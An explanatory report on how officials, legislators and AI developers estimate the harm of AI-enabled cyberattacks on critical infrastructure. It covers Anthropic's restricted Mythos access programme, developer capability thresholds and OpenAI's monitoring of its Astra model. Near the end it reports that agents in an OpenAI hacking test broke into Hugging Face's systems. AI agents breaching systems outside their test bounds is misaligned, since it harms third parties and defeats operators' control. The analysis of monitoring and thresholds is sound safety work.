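# AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure: how officials and developers estimate the damage, and how the estimates shape access to AI models

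## What counts as a major attack on critical infrastructure, and how its size is measured

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy, or public health and safety. Examples include electricity, water supply, hospitals, banking and payments, and telephone and internet networks. The United States recognises 16 such sectors, most of them privately owned, and nearly all of them depend on computers that someone could attack remotely. Governments and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models warn that these models could help attackers do so. They express the possible harm in people affected, dollars or deaths, and these figures have begun to influence who may use a new model and when its developer releases it. The figures differ in meaning because officials, legislators and companies count different things.

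### Control systems, and failures that spread

A utility or a hospital runs two broad kinds of computer system. The office network handles email, billing and records. Operational technology consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, for example by tripping circuit breakers, opening valves or setting the dose of chlorine in drinking water. An intruder on the office network can steal or lock data, while one who reaches the operational technology can stop the service and sometimes damage the machinery. An attack on the office network can also stop the service, because a company that cannot tell how far an intruder has got may switch off its own equipment as a precaution.

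Failures also spread from one sector to another, usually starting with electricity. Water utilities need power for pumping and treatment, so in an outage pressure drops once the storage tanks drain. Card terminals, cash machines and mobile masts also need power, and their batteries often last only hours. Hospitals have generators, but these burn diesel, which trucks bring from depots whose pumps need power. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, a Newsweek article by Matthews, cites a 2018 warning from the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, that a major grid failure could disrupt water, communications, transport, banking, fuel and healthcare.

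Because of these links, harm rises disproportionately as an outage goes on. Batteries and tanks can cover most of a six-hour blackout but not a six-day one, during which even repair crews start to run short of fuel and working telephones. Damage estimates therefore depend heavily on how long recovery is assumed to take, and there is little evidence on recovery times. *Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Prioritization* (Jablanski 2023), an Atlantic Council proposal for ranking attacks on operational technology, notes that no large-scale data exist on the average time to recover from a cyberattack.

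### People, days, money and deaths

The largest figure for an attack is usually its reach, the number of people it could affect, however mildly or briefly. Analysts can get this figure from a utility's customer list without knowing anything about the attack. Fewer people actually lose service, often far fewer, because operators reroute supply or switch to manual control. Multiplying the number who lose service by the length of the outage in days gives person-days. Financial losses and deaths are separate measures, and neither can be reliably estimated from the others.

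Four invented attacks show how far the measures can disagree.

| Invented attack | People who depend on the system | People who lose service | Length | Person-days | Cost | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional blackout | 5 million | 2 million | 6 hours | 500,000 | $150 million | 0 |
| Town water plant | 60,000 | 60,000 | 30 days | 1.8 million | $80 million | 2 |
| Hospital group | 400,000 | 8,000 | 10 days | 80,000 | $60 million | 12 |
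| Payments company | 20 million | 300,000 | 1 day | 300,000 | $1.2 billion | 0 |

The attack on the payments company has the largest reach, but only one in 67 of the people who depend on the company notices anything. It also costs the most, because the company has to replace thousands of wiped machines. The blackout cuts off service to the most people. The water plant attack has the smallest reach in the table but the most person-days. The hospital attack ranks last on person-days and cost, but kills more people than the other three combined. All of these rankings are correct, so a speaker who wants an attack to sound large can usually find a column in which it does, and a headline about "millions affected" doesn't show which column the number came from.

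Person-days don't measure how badly an outage affects each person. A million people without power for one day count the same as ten thousand without it for a hundred days, although the second group would probably have to leave home. A day without card payments also counts the same as a day without water.

### The US severity scale, from white to black

The US government has had an official scale since July 2016, when President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) on how federal agencies coordinate after a cyber incident. The directive's Cyber Incident Severity Schema has six levels, each with a colour. AMU Edge's *White House releases new Cyber Incident Severity Schema* summarises the wording for public health and safety, and the official text applies similar wording to national security, the economy and other interests. For the top level, CISA's *Federal Incident Notification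 Guidelines* give the full definition. (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps protect these systems.)

| Level | Colour | What the level means | Place in the national response plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or inconsequential event | None |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to affect public health or safety, security or the economy | None |
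| 2 | Yellow | May affect them | In scope under the 2024 draft |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a demonstrable impact | "Significant cyber incident" |
| 4 | Red | Likely to have a significant impact | "Significant cyber incident" |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government, or American lives | "Significant cyber incident" |

The scale doesn't specify numbers of people, hours or dollars. Levels 1 to 4 combine how likely an impact is with how big it would be, and Level 5 also includes how soon it would happen. Read literally, the phrase about lives has no minimum, so the invented hospital attack might count as black while the blackout, with 250 times as many people cut off, might only reach orange. Officials are supposed to settle such cases by judgement. CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) describes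 the schema as a qualitative baseline, not a quantitative tool for risk analysis, and tells users to weigh an incident's scope and scale when they choose a level.

Researchers at the University of Maryland objected to this looseness. CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019) makes the complaint that PPD-41 neither drew important distinctions between types of incident nor supplied a standard method for ranking them from 0 to 5. CISA does have a scoring system that feeds the scale. As Cyber Policy Portal describes it, each category of question has a weight, each answer has a score, and the result is a weighted average between 0 and 100:

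score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here *r* is the score for an answer and *w* is the weight of its category. The total maps to a colour. CISA's own analysts, rather than the agency that reports the incident, assess two of the categories that matter most for infrastructure: the potential impact and the dependence of other sectors on the victim. The formula makes ratings more consistent, but the scores that go into it still depend on judgement.

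An incident's level determines how the government organises its response. Under CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2016), an incident rated 3 or higher is "significant", and federal agencies may then form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body that runs the joint response. Three federal cyber centres rate incidents together and may consult the owners of the affected systems. The plan sets out who leads what but contains no operational instructions. It expects that the vast majority of incidents will never reach Level 3.

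CISA published the draft update on 16 December 2024, the first proposed change to the plan since 2016, according to The Record's *CISA releases first draft of updated National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. The draft would bring Level 2 incidents into scope and limit the plan to the cyber side of an event. If an attack cut off a city's water, other federal emergency arrangements would deal with the loss of water. CISA (2024) extended the comment period to 14 February 2025. No final version appears to have followed. A July 2025 copy of CISA's *NCIRP Background* page lists the December 2016 plan as the current one, and Matthews, writing later, still calls the update a draft.

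Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has used six categories since 2018 and applies them in the same way to every sector, from national infrastructure to small businesses and individuals. US agencies have written their own versions of the schema for particular sectors, and CISA concedes that a rating in one sector may not match a rating in another. These versions suit responders, who know their own sector, but they make the colours a poor basis for comparing, say, an attack on a water system with one on a bank.

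### The legal line in California and New York

Two American states have put numerical thresholds into law for a different purpose. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, places duties on developers of "frontier models", which are models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its central term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

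Two further conditions narrow the term. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
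- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second item, which matters most for infrastructure, covers a model that attacks a power company on its own. It seems to exclude an attack in which a gang directs the model step by step, however many people die, because humans supervised the model's conduct. That exclusion is in tension with the act's findings, where the legislature mentions AI-enabled hacking among the catastrophic risks that prompted the act, but the duties come from the definition rather than the findings.

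The single-incident condition excludes a campaign of a hundred separate attacks that cost $50 million each, although the total is $5 billion. The act counts damage to both tangible and intangible property but excludes falls in share value. It does not mention lost output, which makes up much of the cost of a long blackout, so a court might have to decide how much of that loss is "property". The act also does not consider reach or duration. Of the four invented attacks, only the one on the payments company could qualify under the act, and only if a model had acted without supervision and the wiped machines and data accounted for most of the cost.

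The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses California's definition almost word for word, including the single-incident condition and the exclusion of share values. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

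Both states changed the casualty threshold while drafting their bills. An earlier version of California's bill set it at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's bill once used the term "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Drafters later halved the casualty figure but kept the dollar figure, which suggests that the casualty threshold came more from negotiation than from measurement.

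The statutory figure shapes release decisions indirectly, through tests that large developers write themselves, and exceeding it does not trigger a ban on a model. These developers must set their own thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, review their assessments when they decide whether to deploy, and publish summaries with each new model. They must also report actual harm within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

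### The record before AI tools mattered

The best-documented cases come from well before the AI incidents of 2026. The *SNRA 2015 Cyber risk scoping study*, part of a US assessment of national risks, includes the judgement that the chance of a catastrophic attack by any particular actor was remote, and that a steady run of low-to-moderate attacks, whose costs would add up, was more likely.

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power in western Ukraine. They used passwords stolen from three regional electricity distributors to get into the companies' control software and open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. The US government's industrial control systems response team, which interviewed staff at the companies, put the number affected at about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within roughly six hours by driving out and closing the breakers by hand. The customer count is fairly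 reliable because it comes from the distributors, but it counts accounts, and one account may serve a whole household. The duration is less certain because power returned at different times in different places. Even if every account had lost power for the full six hours, the total would be 56,250 customer-days, or about 140,000 person-days at two and a half people per account. That total doesn't include the damage to control equipment, which forced the distributors to run parts of their networks manually long after power returned.

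In the NotPetya attack of June 2017, Russian military hackers planted destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software spread by itself to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The usual cost figure, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg, who published it in Wired in 2018. The government did not publish its method. Greenberg also listed losses for six large companies, from $870 million at Merck to $129 million at Reckitt Benckiser, which add up to about $2.3 billion. Outsiders cannot check the remaining three-quarters of the official estimate. NotPetya very probably did more than $1 billion of damage, but the $10 billion figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude. There is no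 comparable count of the people who lost a service.

In the Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021, criminals locked files on the company's business network and demanded a ransom. They are not known to have reached the operational technology, but Colonial itself shut down the pipeline and kept it closed for about five days. The company says the line carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. That figure shows how much the region depends on the pipeline, not how much fuel it lost in the shutdown. Fuel already in storage kept most drivers supplied, while panic buying emptied thousands of filling stations, some of them in places the pipeline does not serve. No estimate of the wider economic cost has become the accepted figure. The ransom is the most exact number in any of these cases, but it is nearly useless as a measure of the damage. It was 75 bitcoin, then worth about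 $4.4 million, and is well established because the chief executive confirmed the payment and the Justice Department traced and recovered most of the coins.

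## Anthropic's estimate of 100 million people affected, and how it guided access to Claude Mythos

In June 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models, published an estimate that a cyberattack could affect more than 100 million people. The estimate appeared in its explanation of which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Two months earlier the company had decided not to release the model to the public.

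### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic announced that decision on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch statement for a restricted-access programme. Selected organisations would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic later put the total at roughly 50. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay for usage.

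According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

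Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to fix as much as they could first. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. In a 22 May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that no company had yet developed safeguards strong enough for models of this kind.

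From the start, Anthropic considered how widely the partners' systems were used, but it gave no figure for any one partner. At the launch it described those systems as "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface". The programme's web page, Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, refers to infrastructure that billions of people depend on. In May Anthropic argued that fixing the partners' code lowers the risk for "billions of end users".

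### The June estimate

On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) names power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware as industries that the first group had covered poorly. Many of the new partners were vendors whose code large numbers of other organisations rely on. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on the code any partner maintains could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them, "a major attack could affect more than 100 million people".

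Anthropic did not explain how it arrived at the 100 million figure. It did not define "affect" or give a duration or probability. "Most partners" could mean just over half of them or nearly all. Anthropic mentioned no deaths or dollar losses, so it was not using "catastrophic" as California and New York law define it.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a method for the estimate since. Its August and October announcements about wider access don't mention the figure. It also did not publish a full list of the new partners, as ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens* notes, so outsiders cannot rebuild the estimate from customer numbers. Trade publications repeated it anyway. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) cites it to show why including communications companies matters. ComplexDiscovery turned the possibility into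 a prediction by changing "could affect" to "would affect".

The figure seems to describe the kind of organisation Anthropic was looking for, rather than a requirement for entry. If it holds only for "most" partners, Anthropic admitted some that fall below it. Every organisation also had to meet security requirements.

### What the figure could count

Press reports about the new partners allow a rough check of the estimate. ComplexDiscovery, relaying reporting by TechCrunch and the Financial Times, lists 14 countries for the expanded group. Only two of them, India and Japan, have more than 100 million inhabitants. In the other 12, even a water company or phone network that served the whole country would have fewer than 100 million domestic customers. In the United States, the largest grid operator, PJM, covers about 67 million people. For most partners, the estimate must therefore include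 people in several countries who depend on the partner's software through another organisation, or people who would suffer from knock-on failures. Vendors fit this description best, and Anthropic says that most of the new organisations provide critical infrastructure to many more countries than those they are based in.

An estimate for a vendor could have up to four parts:

person-days lost = D × s × l × t

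*D* is the number of people who depend on operators that use the vendor's software. *s* is the share of those people whose operator the attack reaches, which depends on who runs the vulnerable version and whether an attacker can connect to it. *l* is the share of that group who lose service, and *t* is the length of the outage in days. Anthropic could have estimated *D* from customer numbers, but the other three terms depend on the details of an attack that has not happened. The published figure is therefore probably *D* or close to it.

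The other terms matter a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that electricity companies serving 100 million people all run their networks with one vendor's software, and an attacker finds a flaw in it.

| Invented outcome | People who depend on the software | People who lose power | Length | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief outage everywhere | 100 million | 100 million | 30 minutes | 2.1 million |
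| Long outage in a few places | 100 million | 1 million | 7 days | 7 million |
| Long outage everywhere | 100 million | 100 million | 7 days | 700 million |

A company could describe any of these attacks in advance as one that "could affect" 100 million people. In the first, most households would have to do little more than reset a clock. The second would cause more than three times as many lost person-days as the first, even though 99 percent of the people who depend on the software would keep their power. The third would cause 336 times as many as the first, and the failure would spread to other sectors within days.

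The estimate can also be compared with a real failure. CrowdStrike, a security company that later became a Glasswing launch partner, frequently updates the protective software on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty update, which crashed Windows machines and left many unable to restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines one at a time. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Hospitals postponed procedures and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 over five days, disrupting travel for some 1.3 million passengers. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, using a model rather than adding up reported losses.

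Nobody has a reliable count of the people affected by the CrowdStrike outage. For the total to reach 100 million, each crashed machine would have had to disrupt about 12 people, which is much more likely for an airport check-in desk than for an office laptop. A failure at a vendor of CrowdStrike's size could therefore plausibly affect 100 million people, if "affect" includes a delayed flight or a postponed appointment. It is much less plausible that 100 million people lost something essential for days, since electricity and water supplies largely kept running during the outage.

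CrowdStrike caused the 2024 outage by mistake and began helping its customers at once. An attacker who controlled its update system could have done more damage by wiping customers' machines, as the NotPetya attackers did. The outage is good evidence that one vendor's code can stop airlines, banks and hospitals on the same morning, but a poor guide to how long a deliberate attack would last.

### The case for choosing partners by reach

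Even a vague estimate can help in deciding who gets access first. Anthropic could not safely give Mythos Preview to everyone who wanted it, because partners could also use it to find ways into other people's systems. Each additional partner also gives thieves another place to steal access from. ComplexDiscovery reports that the technology analyst Carmi Levy raised this concern about the June expansion and pointed to two earlier breaches involving the model.

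Because places are scarce, it makes sense to give them to the organisations whose repairs protect the most people. A vendor that fixes a flaw in a pump controller protects the customers of every water utility that installs the update, whereas a utility that fixes its own systems protects only its own customers. An attacker who finds the flaw first can use it against every utility that uses the controller. Anthropic gives the example of wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so an attacker could have run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The library's developers had to correct the code only once, though device makers still had to pass the correction on.

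Reach can also be estimated without forecasting the attack. In June 2026 no one could say which undiscovered flaw criminals would find or what they would do with it, but it was possible to say roughly how many people relied on a given vendor. A rough estimate is enough to rank applicants, because even one that is wrong by a factor of three still separates a vendor that 200 million people rely on from a town water plant that serves 60,000.

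Speed mattered because the advantage would be temporary. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and thought those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, gave a shorter estimate in April. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, he said that open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's controls, would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. If either forecast was roughly right, there was no time to assess thousands of small operators one by one, and a few hundred vendors were a better place to start.

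This is a strong argument for including vendors, but it doesn't show that reach should be the main criterion. The benefit of admitting a partner depends on both how many people rely on it and how much the model reduces their risk. Access could make a bigger difference to a small maker of medical equipment with no security staff than to a large software company that already employs hundreds. Better code also does little against intruders who log in with real passwords, as the attackers did at the Ukrainian electricity distributors in 2015. And a fix protects nobody until operators install it, and installation was already the slow part of the process.

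### Commercial interest, and the evidence from the flaws

Anthropic had commercial reasons to publish a large number, since it makes the model look powerful and a place in the programme valuable. According to ComplexDiscovery, the company filed confidentially on 1 June, the day before the expansion, to sell shares to the public, after a funding round in May that valued it at roughly $1 trillion. ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing* gives Anthropic's limited computing capacity as another reason for the restricted release. If that is right, the company might have had to ration the model even without a safety concern.

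Critics questioned early on whether Anthropic's warnings in general were a form of marketing. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, noted in April that AI developers' ominous statements about their own products can come across as a strange form of marketing. Ontinue's *The Scariest Thing About Anthropic Is How Well they make Fear Resonate* compares the company's safety documents to a sales presentation in which the threats grow darker until the product appears. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, was struck by how little evidence came with the launch, and recalls in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) wondering whether it was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign". Ontinue and VulnCheck sell security services, so they too have an interest in how customers see Anthropic.

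The timing is weak evidence of motive. Anthropic says the expansion followed several weeks of work with partners and the US government, and a company that withholds its best model gives up sales. The charge is stronger against the 100 million figure, because only Anthropic knows what it is based on.

Much more evidence is available about the model's abilities. Anthropic reported that by 22 May, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the top two grades of severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack.

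The model rated 6,202 flaws in open-source projects as high or critical. Anthropic had six outside security firms check 1,752 of these, apart from a few it checked itself. The reviews found that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent deserved the rating. More than a quarter of those checked were real flaws whose severity the model had overstated.

Later counts of flaws were far larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own open-source scans had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were high or critical in severity. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, the partners' figure comes from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times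 higher. That extrapolation is shaky because the partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer the survey.

Public reports of security flaws also jumped in June 2026, when 21 organisations published about 1,500 high or critical flaws, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The research group Epoch AI made the count, which is described in The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*.

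Garrity's own count is much less favourable to Anthropic. By 9 November, VulnCheck could attribute 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had used. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. Those reports came through a newer service that leaves more of the checking to the developers, so they don't directly contradict the 90.6 percent figure. But that figure is generous, because Anthropic (2026) counts a finding on its disclosure dashboard as a true positive even if it duplicates another or the developers decide not to fix it.

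Cornelißen (2026) partly answers VulnCheck in *Glasswing* by noting that outsiders can see only the open-source findings, not what partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix in their own products. The small number of attacks could mean either that the flaws were of little use to attackers or that defenders fixed them in time.

Mozilla and others found real flaws in very widely used software, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger. But these results don't support the figure of 100 million, because a count of flaws doesn't measure how many people would lose a service, or for how long, if someone exploited one.

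### Access after June

Anthropic's later rules gave less weight to who the user was and more to what the user could do with the model. On 21 August it added Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to a product that scans a customer's own code and suggests repairs. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model. A user who gets only a list of flaws and suggested patches can do much less harm, so Anthropic could offer the product to its business customers generally, whatever their reach.

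On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a three-tier scheme, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Both individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer these applications within two days. Red Team Access adds authorised attack testing and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access, with up to 25 users, is for attack tests on systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Existing Glasswing members move into this top tier.

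Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. The government had ordered a suspension of access to Mythos 5 in June. In April Platformer had raised the concern that the programme concentrated power in a single private company, but Anthropic no longer vets these organisations alone.

No tier requires an organisation to serve a minimum number of people. Anthropic states that operating critical infrastructure "doesn't by itself qualify" an organisation for Specialized Access and that Defense Access suits most operators. An electricity company with millions of customers would therefore normally get Defense Access, the lowest tier. A small testing firm that does not serve the public could apply for the highest tier if it is authorised to test power grids by attacking them and can show that the middle tier is not enough for the work.

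## Capability thresholds tied to severe harm, and their use in release decisions

Someone has to guess how an attack would unfold to turn a figure like Anthropic's 100 million into an estimate of damage. Several AI developers avoid such guesses by starting from the harm. They decide in advance what scale of harm they must prevent, list the abilities that could let a model contribute to it, and commit to added safeguards or restrictions when a model shows one of them. Such a stated level of ability is called a capability threshold. A developer can test for it in a laboratory before any attack, but the test can't confirm that a model with the ability would cause harm on the chosen scale.

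### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

The clearest example of a threshold affecting a release comes from OpenAI, the US company that develops ChatGPT. Its thresholds appear in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a document first published in December 2023. The framework covers only risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

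Even on the lowest reading, that means 2,000 casualties or $200 billion in damage, which is 40 times the casualty figure and 200 times the dollar figure in California and New York law. If the White House estimate of $10 billion is right, NotPetya reached a twentieth of OpenAI's dollar figure. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work also deals with lesser harms. In some ways the definition is broader than the state laws. It covers economic damage in general, so the output lost in a long blackout would count, and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

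The framework has two levels for cyberattacks. Both refer to "hardened" targets, meaning systems with strong protection. The higher level also refers to zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that the software's developers don't yet know about.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Build zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
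| Harm OpenAI expects | Many more attacks of existing kinds, which could tip the balance against defenders | Catastrophe caused by one actor, for example by hacking military or industrial systems |
| What OpenAI must do | Have strong safeguards against misuse before release | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified what a Critical standard requires |

The Critical rules apply even to a model that OpenAI does not plan to release, because the model might attack systems from inside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice under the oversight of a board committee.

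These definitions still appear to be in force. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December, and in November it was still rating models as High or Critical.

### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers

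Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, bases its threshold on the result of an attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the September 2025 version of the laboratory's safety framework, under which a model reaches the threshold when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind must therefore compare that harm with the harm attackers could do without generative AI. OpenAI's cyber levels do not specify such a comparison.

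A model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold. For example, a model that automates a type of attack criminals can already carry out cheaply with ordinary tools has the ability OpenAI describes, but it might add very little harm. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what the public would want to know, but applying it requires estimating the extra attacks, successes and damage, which OpenAI's method avoids. Anterola and colleagues propose translating the companies' thresholds into a common measure, dollars of expected harm per year.

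Anthropic has had no cyber threshold since February 2026. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's equivalent of OpenAI's framework, described automated destructive attacks as a possible serious risk but left the exact threshold and safeguards undecided. Version 3.0 dropped the category. As Anterola and colleagues point out, Anthropic still tests its models' hacking abilities, but it has not committed to adding safeguards in response to any result. It nevertheless withheld Mythos Preview from the public within two months of the change. Without a threshold, Anthropic could act on its own judgement, but outsiders had no published rule to check the decision against.

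Other developers are more specific about infrastructure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the published policies. Microsoft's High level covers meaningfully helping attackers of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks, "including on critical infrastructure". One of the conditions set by Magic, a small AI developer, is that a malicious person with three months, $1 million of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Meta starts from outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and works out which abilities would produce them.

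Magic's numbers describe the attacker's resources but not how many people would lose a service. Jackson and colleagues argue more generally that industry thresholds are weakly linked to evidence and usually do not specify who would attack what, and how. This criticism also applies to OpenAI's levels, because the framework names industrial systems as a possible target but does not explain how an exploit would lead to thousands of deaths.

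### What the UK's cyber ranges measure

Much of the public evidence on complete attacks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts. Only Mythos Preview had done so before, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it later succeeded in 6 of 10. OpenAI reports a success rate of 7 in 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model.

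Ten attempts are too few to rank the models reliably. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would succeed 3 or fewer times about a quarter of the time, and 6 or more times about as often, so chance alone could explain the difference between the two Mythos Preview scores. It is more certain that several models can now complete a long attack without help.

Success rates on a 32-step test can rise quickly because every step has to work. If one failure ends the attempt, a model that completes each step 95 percent of the time will finish the test about 19 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will finish about 72 percent of the time. Real models can often retry a failed step, but the arithmetic shows how a small gain in reliability at each step could take a model from succeeding occasionally to succeeding most of the time.

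The institute has a separate range, Cooling Tower, that simulates an industrial control system, so its results are more relevant to a power station than the corporate-network score. GPT-5.5 did not complete it, and Digital Watch reported that no model had yet done so. The institute later reported that Mythos Preview had completed both Cooling Tower and the corporate-network range.

Even so, completing a range does not show that a model could complete an attack on a utility. Digital Watch notes that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for setting off alerts. If, for example, defenders had a 5 percent chance of detecting and removing the intruder at each of the 32 steps, the model that succeeded 72 percent of the time without opposition would succeed only about 14 percent of the time. However, a real attacker could give the model many more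 than ten attempts and target many weakly defended organisations, which would raise the chance of at least one success.

The corporate range also begins from a fixed point of entry, so the scores do not measure how often a model could break into a company. A simulated control system leaves out much of what determines the damage at a real plant, including the condition of the machinery and the staff who can run it by hand. A model could carry out every step the attackers took in the 2015 Ukrainian blackout and still cause only a short outage if crews again closed the breakers by hand.

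Cyber ranges also don't test whether a model can attack at scale, because they test it against one network at a time. Harm at OpenAI's severe level would probably require attacks on many operators at about the same time, each with different equipment and procedures, or on one vendor whose software they all use.

### GPT-6 Astra: from a possible Critical rating to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had Critical abilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from internal tests and expert assessments. Without waiting for confirmation, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and said it would ask government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. It also began monitoring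 every use of Astra as an agent, meaning a model that takes actions on a computer, such as running programs or sending messages over a network.

Another incident makes it harder to judge how much of the delay the threshold caused. In July, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the wider slowdown to both the break-in and the early evidence on Astra. The threshold was not the only cause, but OpenAI reserved its strictest security rules for Astra and for cyber-related work.

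OpenAI estimated that monitoring under those rules added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the model use it covered. If the monitoring system detected a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

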